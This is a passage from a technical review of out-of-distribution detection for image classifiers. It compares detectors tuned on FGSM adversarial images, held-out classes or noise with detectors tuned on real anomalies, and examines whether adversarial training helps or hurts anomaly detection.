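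| Lee and colleagues | Gaussian density around the nearest class, by layer | DeepFool | SVHN, Tiny ImageNet, LSUN |
| Raghuram and colleagues | Mix of classes among the nearest neighbours | FGSM, PGD, CW and an attack on their detector | SVHN, CIFAR-100 and typeface letters |
| Borji | Distance from the nearest class in the network's features | PGD and large perturbations | SVHN |
| Atienza and colleagues | Distance to near neighbours of the same class | FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack | Several near and far datasets |

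An image can be unusual by one of these quantities and normal by another. If two channels always rise and fall together on normal images, an image with one high and the other low is very unusual, even though each value may be common by itself. The mix of classes among an image's nearest neighbours doesn't depend on how far away they are, so an unknown object could be far from all the training data and still have nine dogs and a cat as its ten nearest neighbours, just as an ordinary dog might.

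Borji found that the Mahalanobis detector caught all the large-perturbation images, but a nearest-neighbour detector based on cosine similarity caught none of them. Cosine similarity compares the directions of feature vectors and ignores their lengths. One likely explanation is that lowering the loss makes the features longer without turning them away from the correct class. On a small vision transformer, a different type of network, the Mahalanobis detector caught only 43% to 50% of the images.

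An attacker can also remove the signal deliberately. When Borji added a small penalty on Mahalanobis distance to the attack, the detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. The images stayed as far from the originals as before, and the network still gave at least 99% of them their original label. Perturbed images therefore don't have to lie in low-density regions of the feature space. Ordinary attacks often put them there because their objectives, like FGSM's, don't reward staying close to the training data.

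Natural anomalies don't always lie in sparse regions either. On ImageNet, SPADE's AUROC was between 85.3% and 95.9% on three far-OOD datasets, but only 61.9% and 78.0% on two near-OOD ones, where the softmax baseline did better. Many unfamiliar objects that resemble the training classes must have features close to those of normal images. A surrogate that stands out because it is far from the training data is a poor guide to these anomalies, even when it stands out in the same layers as house numbers or scenes.

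## How detectors tuned on FGSM examples perform on natural anomalies

The practical test of tuning a detector on FGSM images is how many natural anomalies it then catches, however alike the two kinds of input look inside a network. Researchers can measure this by tuning the same detector twice, once on natural anomalies and once on FGSM images, and testing both versions on natural anomalies. Lee and colleagues did so when they introduced tuning on FGSM images, and a few later studies have made similar comparisons with other detectors and other substitutes for natural anomalies.

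### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee and colleagues trained a DenseNet and a ResNet on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and tested each network on three natural datasets. To tune a detector on real anomalies, they took 1,000 images from the same dataset as the test anomalies, which is the most favourable case. The table shows the percentage of anomalies caught at the usual threshold, first after tuning on real anomalies and then after tuning on FGSM images.

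| Classifier | SVHN (CIFAR-10 for the SVHN classifiers) | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.8 → 89.6 | 95.0 → 94.9 | 97.2 → 97.2 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 82.5 → 62.2 | 86.6 → 87.2 | 91.4 → 91.4 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 96.8 → 97.5 | 99.9 → 99.9 | 100 → 100 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.4 → 75.8 | 97.1 → 95.5 | 98.9 → 98.1 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 91.9 → 41.9 | 90.9 → 70.3 | 90.9 → 56.6 |
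| ResNet, SVHN | 98.4 → 94.1 | 99.9 → 99.2 | 99.9 → 99.9 |

FGSM tuning reduced performance by less than five percentage points in 13 of the 18 pairs, including seven with no loss. In the other five pairs, performance fell by 20 to 50 points. The average fell from 94.7% to 86.2%, but few pairs had a loss close to that 8.5-point average.

All four CIFAR networks lost the most on house numbers, which also differed from the other anomalies in Lee and colleagues' plots of which layers expose which anomalies. FGSM tuning may therefore have weighted the wrong layers for house numbers, though confirming this would require comparing the fitted weights. The loss also depended on the network. On LSUN, the CIFAR-100 DenseNet lost nothing and the CIFAR-100 ResNet lost 34 points, although both were trained on the same data and tested on the same anomalies, so an engineer could not have predicted the difference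 from the data alone.

FGSM tuning can still be better than no tuning. With the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the plain distance at the last layer caught 54.5% of house numbers, and FGSM tuning gave about half the improvement that tuning on real house numbers did. Lee and colleagues also tested the two additions separately, tuning each on house numbers. Preprocessing raised the rate to 92.3%, and combining layers raised it to 91.5%. Both rates were higher than the rate for the two additions together when tuned on FGSM images.

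Weighting the layers equally requires no surrogates, so it makes a stricter comparison. Hsu and colleagues report equal-weight results for the two CIFAR DenseNets. FGSM tuning beat equal weights in five of the six pairs, by between 4 and 19 points, and lost by one point on house numbers with CIFAR-10. The two teams trained separate networks, so the smaller gaps may mean little, but the surrogates seem to have provided some useful information about the layers. There are no matching figures for the ResNets, where FGSM tuning did worst.

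### The comparison with ODIN

Lee and colleagues write that their detector, tuned on FGSM images, even outperforms ODIN tuned on real anomalies. This is true in 15 of the 18 pairs by the share of anomalies caught. The three exceptions all have house numbers as the anomaly:

| Classifier, with SVHN as the anomaly | Softmax baseline | ODIN, tuned on SVHN | ODIN, tuned on FGSM | Mahalanobis, tuned on FGSM |
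|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 40.2 | 86.2 | 70.5 | 89.6 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 26.7 | 70.6 | 39.8 | 62.2 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 32.5 | 86.6 | 40.3 | 75.8 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 20.3 | 62.7 | 12.2 | 41.9 |

The claim fails in four pairs when measured by AUROC, and one pair is tied. The extra failure is LSUN with the CIFAR-100 ResNet, where the FGSM-tuned Mahalanobis detector caught more anomalies at the usual threshold (56.6% against 45.6%) but had a lower AUROC (82.3% against 85.6%).

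FGSM tuning badly hurt ODIN's performance. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, FGSM-tuned ODIN caught 12.2% of the house numbers, while the untuned baseline caught 20.3%. The baseline is a special case of ODIN, with the temperature at 1 and no preprocessing, so leaving ODIN's adjustments off would have been better than tuning them on FGSM images. On the SVHN DenseNet, FGSM-tuned ODIN had exactly the same scores as the baseline, presumably because tuning switched both adjustments off.

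A detector with few settings can still be unsafe to tune on FGSM images. ODIN has only two, for preprocessing and temperature, and both act on the classifier's confidence. Some perturbed images get higher confidence than normal ones, so tuning could lead to settings that suit only perturbed images.

### Igeood and a wider range of anomalies

Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022), in *IGEOOD*, repeated the comparison with the same two architectures and more anomaly datasets, including textures, places and characters photographed in natural scenes. They also proposed a detector, Igeood, based on the Fisher-Rao distance, which is the length of the shortest path between two probability distributions in a geometry where distributions are farther apart when their samples are easier to distinguish.

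For the softmax output, the distance between two sets of class probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p, q) = 2 \arccos \sum_k \sqrt{p_k q_k}.$$

It is 0 if the probabilities are the same and $\pi$ if the two share no class. For the inner layers, Igeood models each feature as a Gaussian. When the two Gaussians have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the general formula reduces to

$$\rho = 2\sqrt{2}\, \operatorname{arsinh}\!\left(\frac{|x - \mu|}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

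where $x$ is the image's value for that feature and $\mu$ is the class mean. A feature one standard deviation from the mean has a distance of 0.98, close to what the Mahalanobis distance would give. A feature ten standard deviations away has a distance of only 5.6, so a few extreme features count for less. Igeood squares and sums these distances over the features, takes the square root, and keeps the smallest result for any class. It ignores correlations between features, which the Mahalanobis distance takes into account. As in Lee and colleagues' detector, a logistic regression then combines the layers, along with the softmax score.

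The table shows the average percentage of anomalies caught by detectors tuned on real anomalies and by detectors tuned on FGSM images. The Igeood figures cover four fairly easy anomaly datasets and the Mahalanobis figures cover the wider range, so the two columns can't be compared.

| Classifier | Mahalanobis, wider range | Igeood, four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 76.6 → 75.9 | 97.7 → 94.6 |
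| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 67.2 → 60.4 | 94.2 → 93.3 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 93.3 → 93.7 | 96.3 → 95.8 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 82.5 → 78.6 | 97.7 → 96.3 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 70.4 → 57.4 | 92.4 → 84.8 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 96.8 → 96.3 | 99.2 → 99.0 |

The CIFAR-100 ResNet again lost the most with both detectors. Its worst case was again house numbers, where Igeood's rate fell from 91.6% to 75.2%. A different team found the same weakness in networks it trained itself, so the weakness is unlikely to be an accident of Lee and colleagues' training runs.

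On the wider range of anomalies, FGSM-tuned Igeood caught 79.5% on average and the FGSM-tuned Mahalanobis detector caught 77.0%, but Igeood did better on only three of the six networks. Results also varied between anomaly datasets, with a standard deviation of about 30 points for both CIFAR DenseNets. Gomes and colleagues conclude that adversarial images are enough to tune the settings and combine the features. That conclusion is reasonable for most of their networks, but less so for the CIFAR-100 ResNet.

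They also list the preprocessing size that FGSM tuning selected for the Mahalanobis detector, which was zero for three of the six networks, 0.0005 for two and 0.001 for one. These values may explain part of the loss. In Lee and colleagues' test, preprocessing tuned on house numbers accounted for a large gain on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, and tuning on FGSM images might not show how useful preprocessing is for natural anomalies.

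Another detector in their comparison avoids much of the problem. It compares an input's Gram matrices, which record how pairs of features vary together, with those of the training images. Without any OOD data for tuning, it caught 91.7% of the anomalies in the four datasets on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, while FGSM-tuned Igeood caught 84.8%. The Gram-matrix detector uses features from inside each block as well as the block outputs, so the gain may come from the extra features and not from how it was tuned.

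### Newer detectors and other surrogates

Lee et al. and Gomes et al. compared FGSM images with real anomalies, which a team that needs surrogates doesn't have. Mondal et al. compared FGSM images with two alternatives such a team could use, Gaussian noise and held-out classes.

Classes held out from the training data can serve as surrogate anomalies. With CIFAR-10, an engineer could train a new network on eight of the ten classes and treat the other two as anomalies. These are real photographs of objects the new network was not trained on, so they represent semantic shift, which FGSM images do not. The engineer tunes the detector on the new network and then applies the same settings to the original network, which was trained on all ten classes.

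A single choice of held-out classes could be unrepresentative, so Mondal and colleagues train $N$ networks with different random choices and draw $S$ tuning sets for each. They choose the detector settings $\phi$ that minimize the average loss:

$$\ell(\phi \mid M) = \frac{1}{NS} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{S} L(\phi; f_i, A_{ij}, B_{ij}).$$

Here $M$ is the number of held-out classes, $f_i$ is one of the new networks, and $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ are samples of its known and held-out classes. The loss $L$ is lower when the detector has a higher AUROC. Holding out too few classes gives a narrow range of anomalies, while holding out too many makes the new networks unlike the original. For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues tried one to five held-out classes with ten random choices each, which required training 50 networks. FGSM needs no retraining, only one backward pass per image.

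For the noise images, they drew each pixel from a Gaussian with a mean of 128 on the 0 to 255 scale, using standard deviations of 32, 64 and 128. Their FGSM attack sizes, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1, correspond to about 1, 3 and 26 brightness levels if the pixel scale runs from 0 to 1.

The researchers tuned five post-hoc detectors. Three of them, ReAct, ASH and the nearest-neighbour method, have a single setting each. ReAct caps the network's last-layer activations at a fixed value, because anomalies often cause unusually large ones. ASH sets the smaller activations to zero. VRA has three settings: a cut-off below which activations become zero, a cap on high activations, and a constant added to those in between. PLF uses a more general function made of three straight segments, which has seven settings.

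The tests used networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet) and the full ImageNet-1K. For ImageNet-1K, they used two networks, a ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNet-V2. Each network was tested on five or six anomaly datasets, for a total of 27 comparisons per detector. The next table shows how often each surrogate led to the highest AUROC. The last column gives the average AUROC with held-out classes minus the average with FGSM, in points.

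| Detector | Settings | Held-out classes best | FGSM best | Noise best | Held-out classes minus FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 13 | 5 | 9 | +0.8 |
| ASH | 1 | 4 | 16 | 7 | −0.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1 | 15 | 7 | 2 | −0.1 |
| VRA | 3 | 17 | 4 | 6 | +1.2 |
| PLF | 7 | 22 | 2 | 3 | +2.8 |
| All | | 71 | 34 | 27 | +0.8 |

FGSM and noise tied for best in the three remaining nearest-neighbour comparisons. These counts come from the published AUROC values because the paper's summary is unreliable in places. The paper states that held-out classes gave the best PLF result on all five anomaly datasets for the ImageNet-1K ResNet-50, but they did so on only three, and noise was best on the other two. For ASH on ImageNet-200, the paper reports one win for noise, although FGSM has the highest value in every comparison.

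Tuning on held-out classes won slightly more than half of the comparisons, and its advantage over FGSM was largest for the detectors with the most settings. FGSM was the best surrogate for ASH. Overall, it beat noise in 74 of the 135 comparisons, lost in 49 and tied in 12. A count of wins ignores the size of each difference. All six of the nearest-neighbour detector's wins on CIFAR-10 were by less than 0.1 points, which is smaller than the variation between training runs.

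With CIFAR-10, the choice of surrogate hardly affected the nearest-neighbour detector. Tuning on FGSM examples and tuning on noise gave the same AUROC to two decimal places on every anomaly dataset. At the other extreme, PLF's AUROC on ImageNet-200 with textures as the anomalies was 78.2% after tuning on FGSM examples, 85.4% after tuning on noise and 88.7% after tuning on held-out classes.

The number of settings doesn't explain everything, though. The nearest-neighbour detector has only one setting, but with the ImageNet-1K ResNet-50 and iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals as the anomalies, its AUROC was 86.4% after tuning on FGSM and 63.8% after tuning on noise.

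Mondal and colleagues also list results for the same detectors tuned on real anomalies, using the tuning set from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. The table shows the average AUROC for both kinds of tuning on the three far-OOD datasets for ImageNet-200.

| Detector | Real anomalies | FGSM | Gaussian noise | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 92.3 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| ASH | 93.9 | 94.0 | 92.5 | 92.7 |
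| Nearest neighbours | 93.2 | 92.7 | 91.8 | 91.5 |
| VRA | 93.5 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 92.6 |
| PLF | 93.2 | 81.9 | 84.1 | 90.0 |

The real tuning images came from OpenImage-O, which also supplied one of the three test sets, so the scores in the first column are somewhat inflated. Even so, the detectors with one setting lost very little when tuned on FGSM examples, and ASH lost nothing. PLF lost more than 11 points. Its extra settings didn't help with real tuning data either, since ASH did slightly better with one. Given these results, a team with no real anomalies would have little reason to choose PLF, whichever surrogate it used.

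Mondal and colleagues seem to have been unaware of earlier work on FGSM tuning. They say that, to their knowledge, only noise images had previously been used to tune OOD detectors without a chosen OOD dataset, and they present adversarial images as their own idea for a strong baseline. They cite Lee and colleagues' 2018 paper only for its distance score. They therefore did not test the Mahalanobis detector, which made FGSM tuning known, so there is no comparison between tuning that detector on FGSM examples and tuning it on held-out classes.

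### Choosing the attack size

Published attack sizes differ widely. Gomes and colleagues used sizes close to Lee and colleagues':

| Training data | DenseNet: attack size | DenseNet: accuracy left | ResNet: attack size | ResNet: accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 19.5% | 0.21 | 23.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.20 | 4.5% | 0.20 | 12.5% |
| SVHN | 0.32 | 54.7% | 0.25 | 50.0% |

They do not state the pixel scale for the attack size of 0.20. They standardize their test images, and if the attack size applies to standardized values, 0.20 is roughly 13 brightness levels. If it applies to a scale from 0 to 1, it is 51 levels. Even 13 levels is several times the size of Mondal and colleagues' two smaller attacks, if theirs are measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

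An engineer can't tell from a classifier's accuracy on FGSM images alone whether those images will work as surrogates for natural anomalies. The SVHN networks still classified about half of their FGSM images correctly, yet they lost almost no performance from FGSM tuning. The CIFAR-100 ResNet classified only 12.5% correctly and lost the most. One might expect the reverse, since a correctly classified image is hardly an anomaly. However, the SVHN networks had an easier task, because photographs of objects look nothing like digits, so this is not a fair test of the attack size.

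Mondal and colleagues' rule for choosing the size favours surrogates that are easy to detect, and the two-layer example shows why that is a problem. There, FGSM shifted the two layers' scores by 3 and 0.5, and the detector could use weights fitted to FGSM or equal weights. Suppose the attack size scales both shifts:

| Size of the shift | AUROC on FGSM images, fitted weights | AUROC on FGSM images, equal weights |
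|---|---|---|
| Half | 85.9% | 80.9% |
| Original | 98.4% | 96.0% |
| Double | 99.999% | 99.98% |

The rule would choose the double shift, where the two sets of weights are almost impossible to tell apart. The AUROC on natural anomalies would be no higher, since the fitted weights point in the same direction at every shift size. With a finite tuning set, small chance variations in the sample could then determine which settings the rule chooses.

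Some evidence from held-out classes suggests that the rule leads to poor choices in practice. Mondal and colleagues use the same rule to choose how many classes to hold out. On ImageNet-200 they tried 10, 20, 30 and 40, and their published results for ASH and PLF use 10, which had the lowest average AUROC on real anomalies for both detectors. The differences were under one point. For FGSM, the tables give results at only one attack size per detector, so readers can't check whether another size would have worked better.

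The automatic rule in *phepy*, called t-poking, works in the opposite direction. If the detector's average confidence on normal inputs falls too low, the surrogates are probably too close to the normal data, so the rule increases the step size $t$. Otherwise it decreases $t$, which makes the next surrogates harder to tell from normal inputs. The adjustments become smaller over time so that $t$ settles. On the toy problems, this placed the surrogates just outside the normal data. Drawing step sizes at random also gave a tight boundary, but a blurrier one, because some surrogates overlapped with normal inputs.

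Hard surrogates were more useful in the studies by Fung and colleagues and by Pröll and colleagues, so t-poking has the better rationale. But the evidence for it is thin. It comes from toy problems with at most ten dimensions, where FGSM used the gradients of an ideal reference detector that a real team would not have. *phepy* also uses the surrogates to train a whole classifier, whereas Lee and colleagues use them to choose a few settings. T-poking also doesn't change the direction of the perturbation, so it cannot help if FGSM affects the wrong layers.

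### How much real tuning sets vary

Lee and colleagues and Gomes and colleagues compared tuning on FGSM images with tuning on images from the test anomaly dataset itself. Part of the performance loss in these comparisons comes from not knowing the test anomalies, and would occur with any surrogate. A team that collected some real anomalies for tuning would usually have different ones from those the detector later receives, so it would be fairer to compare FGSM images with such mismatched anomalies.

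Gomes and colleagues measured how much the choice of tuning dataset affects a simpler version of Igeood that uses only the logits and whose only setting is a temperature. They tuned it on each of nine datasets in turn, eight real and one of Gaussian noise, and tested it on the other eight. On a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the average share of anomalies caught ranged from 63.4% to 72.0%.

That range exaggerates the effect of tuning. The softmax baseline has no setting to tune, yet its average ranged from 49.4% to 55.4% in the same experiment, because changing the tuning set also changed the eight datasets left for testing. Igeood's lead over the baseline is a better measure, and it ranged from 10.5 points after tuning on Tiny ImageNet to 16.6 after tuning on CIFAR-100. Tuning on noise gave a lead of 14.0 points, larger than the leads from three of the eight real datasets.

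In the same paper, tuning on FGSM images instead of real anomalies lowered the Mahalanobis detector's performance by about four points on average. The detectors and networks differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but on average FGSM tuning seems to reduce performance about as much as an unlucky choice of real anomalies. In the worst cases, the loss is larger. It could average 13 points with a CIFAR-100 ResNet, and Lee and colleagues' 50-point loss on house numbers is far outside the range.

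Mondal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared real tuning sets for newer detectors. The detectors' ranking changed with the dataset used to tune them, so a published result for a detector tuned on one set of real anomalies is also an uncertain guide.

### Beyond image classification

Almost all of this evidence comes from classifiers of small or medium-sized photographs. The main exception is object detection, where a network draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels each one. *SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) presents a post-hoc detector that classifies the object in each box as normal or anomalous.

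SAFE reads features from a few layers chosen in advance, four in a standard ResNet-50. In these layers a residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output, meets batch normalization. Batch normalization rescales each activation $z$ using the mean and variance of the training data:

$$\text{BN}(z) = \gamma \, \frac{z - \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[z]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{V}_{\text{in}}[z] + c}} + \beta,$$

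where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned and $c$ is a small constant. If an anomaly's activations have a different mean or variance, the rescaling no longer fits and can produce unusually large values. Residual connections help preserve differences between inputs, so Wilson and colleagues expected the signal to survive in these layers.

A small three-layer network then learns to recognize anomalies from the features. It is trained on objects in normal images and on the same objects after FGSM has perturbed the whole image. Both versions use the boxes drawn on the clean image, so their features differ only because of the perturbation.

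Wilson and colleagues used PASCAL-VOC, a standard object dataset, and BDD100K, a set of driving scenes, as normal data. They took the anomalies from COCO and OpenImages, after removing classes found in the normal data. On OpenImages, SAFE reduced the FPR95 from 48.3%, the best earlier result, to 17.7%.

SAFE's result is the most favourable for FGSM surrogates on natural anomalies. It is surprising because SAFE trains a whole network on FGSM images, which gives it far more freedom than PLF to learn the marks of the perturbation. Abbasi and colleagues' classifier, which was also trained on perturbed images, rejected almost no house numbers. SAFE may have done better because it keeps the object detector fixed and uses only layers that tend to react to anomalies. But the main comparison is with detectors that use different features, so it does not separate the effect of FGSM from that of the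 layers. Separating them would require training the same small network on noise or real anomalies.

The other evidence is weaker. Erdil and colleagues' FGSM-tuned detector beat its rivals on brain scans but missed many anomalies. *phepy* includes a test on aerosol trajectories, the only one of these datasets that does not consist of images, but the test is mainly about how to weight synthetic anomalies that overlap with normal data. The weight of a synthetic anomaly at $x$ is

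$$w(x) = 1 - \frac{f_{\text{in}}(x)}{\max\big(f_{\text{in}}(x), f_{\text{out}}(x)\big)},$$

where $f_{\text{in}}$ and $f_{\text{out}}$ are the densities of normal and synthetic inputs. A synthetic point where normal data is at least as dense gets a weight of zero, and one where it is a quarter as dense gets 0.75. Training with weighted synthetic anomalies made the detector's confidence scores more accurate. It could not improve detection much, because the original detector already separated the test anomalies almost perfectly.

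There appear to be no published tests of FGSM-tuned detectors on natural anomalies in text or speech. Text would need a different procedure, because adding a small number to a word does not give another word. An engineer could perturb the vectors that represent the words inside the model, but the result would usually not correspond to any sentence a user could type.

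## Whether robustness to perturbations helps detect natural anomalies

If perturbed images and natural anomalies were forms of the same problem, making a classifier resist perturbations should also help it deal with natural anomalies. Researchers have tested this mainly with adversarial training, which perturbs normal images during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. "Robustness" covers several abilities, and a network can have one without the others. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, these include recognizing a dog after a PGD attack, recognizing a dog photographed at night, and having a detector that flags a rabbit, which belongs to none of its classes.

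Adversarial training also conflicts with FGSM tuning, because it treats a perturbed image of a dog as an ordinary member of the dog class, while FGSM tuning treats it as an anomaly. A network that has learned to ignore perturbations should give a perturbed image much the same features as the original, which would make the two harder to tell apart during FGSM tuning.

### Known classes under natural shift

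Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. They called a shift synthetic if it was made by modifying existing images, for example with noise, simulated fog or a PGD attack, and natural if it used only unmodified images. Their natural test sets included ImageNetV2, which was collected by repeating the process used for the original ImageNet test set; ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes; and video frames. Eighty-six of the classifiers used a method meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation.

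A classifier that is better on ordinary images tends to be better on shifted ones too, so a high score on shifted images doesn't prove that a robustness measure worked. To correct for this, Taori and colleagues took 78 standard models, which had no such measure, and fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted images from its accuracy $x$ on the standard ones. The curve is a straight line in log-odds:

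$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = a + b\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above this curve:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy on standard images and $\text{acc}_2$ the accuracy on shifted ones. A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice, if the measure that made it robust also made it worse at everything. They therefore also computed relative robustness, $\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$, which compares the treated model $f'$ with the untreated model $f$ on the same shifted images.

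Suppose standard models that score 90% on ordinary images score 80% on shifted ones, and those that score 80% on ordinary images score 65% on shifted ones. Suppose also that adversarial training turns a 90% model into one that scores 80% on ordinary images and 72% on shifted ones. Its effective robustness is +7 points, because standard models with the same accuracy on ordinary images score 65% on shifted ones. Its relative robustness is −8 points, because the model scored 80% on shifted images before adversarial training.

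The curve predicting accuracy under natural shift from ordinary accuracy explained nearly all the variation between standard models on ImageNetV2, about 95% on ObjectNet and one set of video frames, and 83% on another set of video frames. Robustness to synthetic shifts at best weakly predicted robustness to natural ones, and most robustness interventions gave no benefit on natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, but it didn't help reliably. The best such model on ImageNetV2-style shifts had an effective robustness of only 2.1 points, and a model trained on 300 million images had slightly less than zero.

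Adversarial training did improve effective robustness in one natural setting, video. In the video tests, a classifier is correct on a frame only if it classifies every neighbouring frame correctly. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other. Of the natural tests, this one most resembles an attack, since the frames differ only slightly and a single error counts as a failure. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 models had an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points on the two sets, so on average they were less accurate on these videos than they would have been without adversarial training.

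Later work has treated the two kinds of shift separately. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that pretraining raised a ResNet-18's score from 62.4% to 81.5% on datasets with controlled shifts, but only from 53.9% to 61.6% on real-world ones. According to *CNS-Bench* (2025), the ranking of classifiers can also change with the severity of a shift, which averaging over severities hides. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training against natural variation instead of small pixel changes. It trains a generative model to reproduce one kind of natural variation, then trains the classifier against the worst variations the generative model can produce. The resulting classifiers handled natural variation better, even at levels beyond those seen in training. As with any tuning set, someone has to know which kind of variation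 to expect.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) also reports synthetic and natural shifts separately, for several ways of adversarially training large pretrained models. It corrects for ordinary accuracy by dividing the drop in accuracy by the original score, which is cruder than using a fitted curve. In the invented example, the standard model with 90% accuracy loses 11% of that accuracy and the one with 80% loses 19%, although neither is more robust than expected.

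All of these tests use images of known classes. They suggest caution about what adversarial training can do in practice, but a classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar pictures of a known class, such as dogs, doesn't determine whether its detector will flag an animal from an unknown class, such as a rabbit.

### Ordinary anomalies after adversarial training

Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020) tested detection directly in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*. They trained one wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 normally and another with adversarial training, using PGD with an attack size of 8, presumably brightness levels out of 255. They ran the same detectors on both networks with unperturbed anomalies. The table shows the percentage of anomalies missed at the usual threshold, first with the normally trained network and then with the adversarially trained one. VOC12 contains photographs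 of common objects, and Internet Photos is a set of 1,000 varied pictures the researchers collected.

| Detector | MNIST | VOC12 | ImageNet | Internet Photos | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 28.2 → 77.9 | 17.8 → 65.3 | 24.7 → 72.8 | 30.3 → 70.9 | 13.3 → 99.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 8.9 → 9.4 | 10.8 → 63.5 | 7.3 → 46.0 | 76.5 → 73.1 | 0 → 0 |
| Network Agnostophobia | 15.6 → 55.2 | 25.3 → 61.4 | 22.2 → 58.6 | 14.0 → 52.9 | 0 → 0 |
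| Outlier Exposure | 18.5 → 71.9 | 23.4 → 68.7 | 31.1 → 68.6 | 24.6 → 57.6 | 0 → 93.7 |

Network Agnostophobia and Outlier Exposure both train the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a set of example outliers. With both methods, the adversarially trained networks still missed most of the photographs. ODIN missed nearly all the noise images, even though they look nothing like CIFAR-10 images.

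The Mahalanobis detector got much worse on VOC12 and ImageNet, but its performance hardly changed on handwritten digits. A likely reason is that it also uses the network's early layers, where white digits on a black background look different from any photograph, regardless of what the network has learned about objects. Its performance also changed little on Internet Photos, but only because it had already missed three quarters of them.

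These results come from one network of each kind, so some of the difference could be chance. But the effect on photographs is much larger than that of changing the architecture. Replacing the wide ResNet with a DenseNet raised ODIN's miss rate on ImageNet from 24.7% to 29.2% and the Mahalanobis detector's from 7.3% to 8.3%. Architecture mattered more on digits, where the same change raised the Mahalanobis detector's miss rate from 8.9% to 23.0%.

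Two of the detectors that Song and colleagues tested don't use the classifier, so adversarial training could not affect them. One is an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct normal images and flags any image it reconstructs badly. It missed 53.5% of the ImageNet pictures. ODIN missed far fewer than that on the ordinary network and far more on the adversarially trained one.

To explain the loss, Song and colleagues plotted the last convolutional layer's features with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. CIFAR-10 images were clearly separate from the anomalies in the ordinary network but overlapped considerably with them in the adversarially trained one. Such plots distort distances, so they are weaker evidence than the miss rates, but the overlap is a plausible explanation. To resist attacks, a network has to stop relying on details that a small perturbation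 can change, and some of those details may distinguish a known class from an unfamiliar object.

In the same experiments, adversarial training did make attacks less successful. Attacks that perturbed ImageNet pictures to both pass ODIN and receive a chosen wrong label succeeded every time against the ordinary network and 20.0% of the time against the adversarially trained one. For the Mahalanobis detector, the success rate fell from 87.1% to 41.0%. Song and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between robustness and detection.

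With the adversarially trained network, ODIN missed 49.2% of the attacked ImageNet images but 72.8% of the unmodified ones, and the unmodified images were harder to detect in all six datasets. The attack aimed both to evade ODIN and to force a particular label, and the second aim evidently made the images easier to detect.

Ordinary image corruption could also make anomalies harder to detect. Song and colleagues applied 22 kinds of corruption to the anomalies. Geometric changes and blurring raised the Mahalanobis detector's miss rate on VOC12 and ImageNet about fivefold, although the researchers had expected blurred or distorted anomalies to look even less like CIFAR-10. The same changes modestly lowered the miss rate on digits and Internet Photos. They ran this test only on networks without adversarial training, so it is unclear whether such training would have helped.

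### Weak and strong adversarial training

An attack size of 8 is fairly strong, and a milder dose might do less harm. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, tested eight adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. They argue that a detector should reject whatever the classifier gets wrong, including misclassified images of known classes, and should accept whatever it gets right. They measure the share of images for which the detector does the opposite:

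$$\text{DER} = \frac{\text{correct but rejected} + \text{wrong but accepted}}{\text{all images}}.$$

The threshold accepts 99% of correctly classified training images. Weak adversarial training barely changed the error rate at this threshold. At an attack size of 1, the softmax baseline had an error rate 15.3 points higher than on the ordinary network, but it still performed close to the best detector for the adversarially trained networks.

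The most detailed evidence comes from Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They compared 56 networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods, and ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each. Earlier studies had often varied the architecture or the dataset at the same time, which made it hard to isolate the effect of training. The eight OOD datasets fell into four groups:

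- near: SSB-Hard and NINCO, whose classes resemble ImageNet's
- far: iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O
- extreme: MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing
- synthetic: artificial test images that imitate problems such as sensor failures

Any detector with settings was tuned separately for each network, using held-out normal images and anomalies. Settings carried over from an ordinary network therefore can't explain a poor result on an adversarially trained one.

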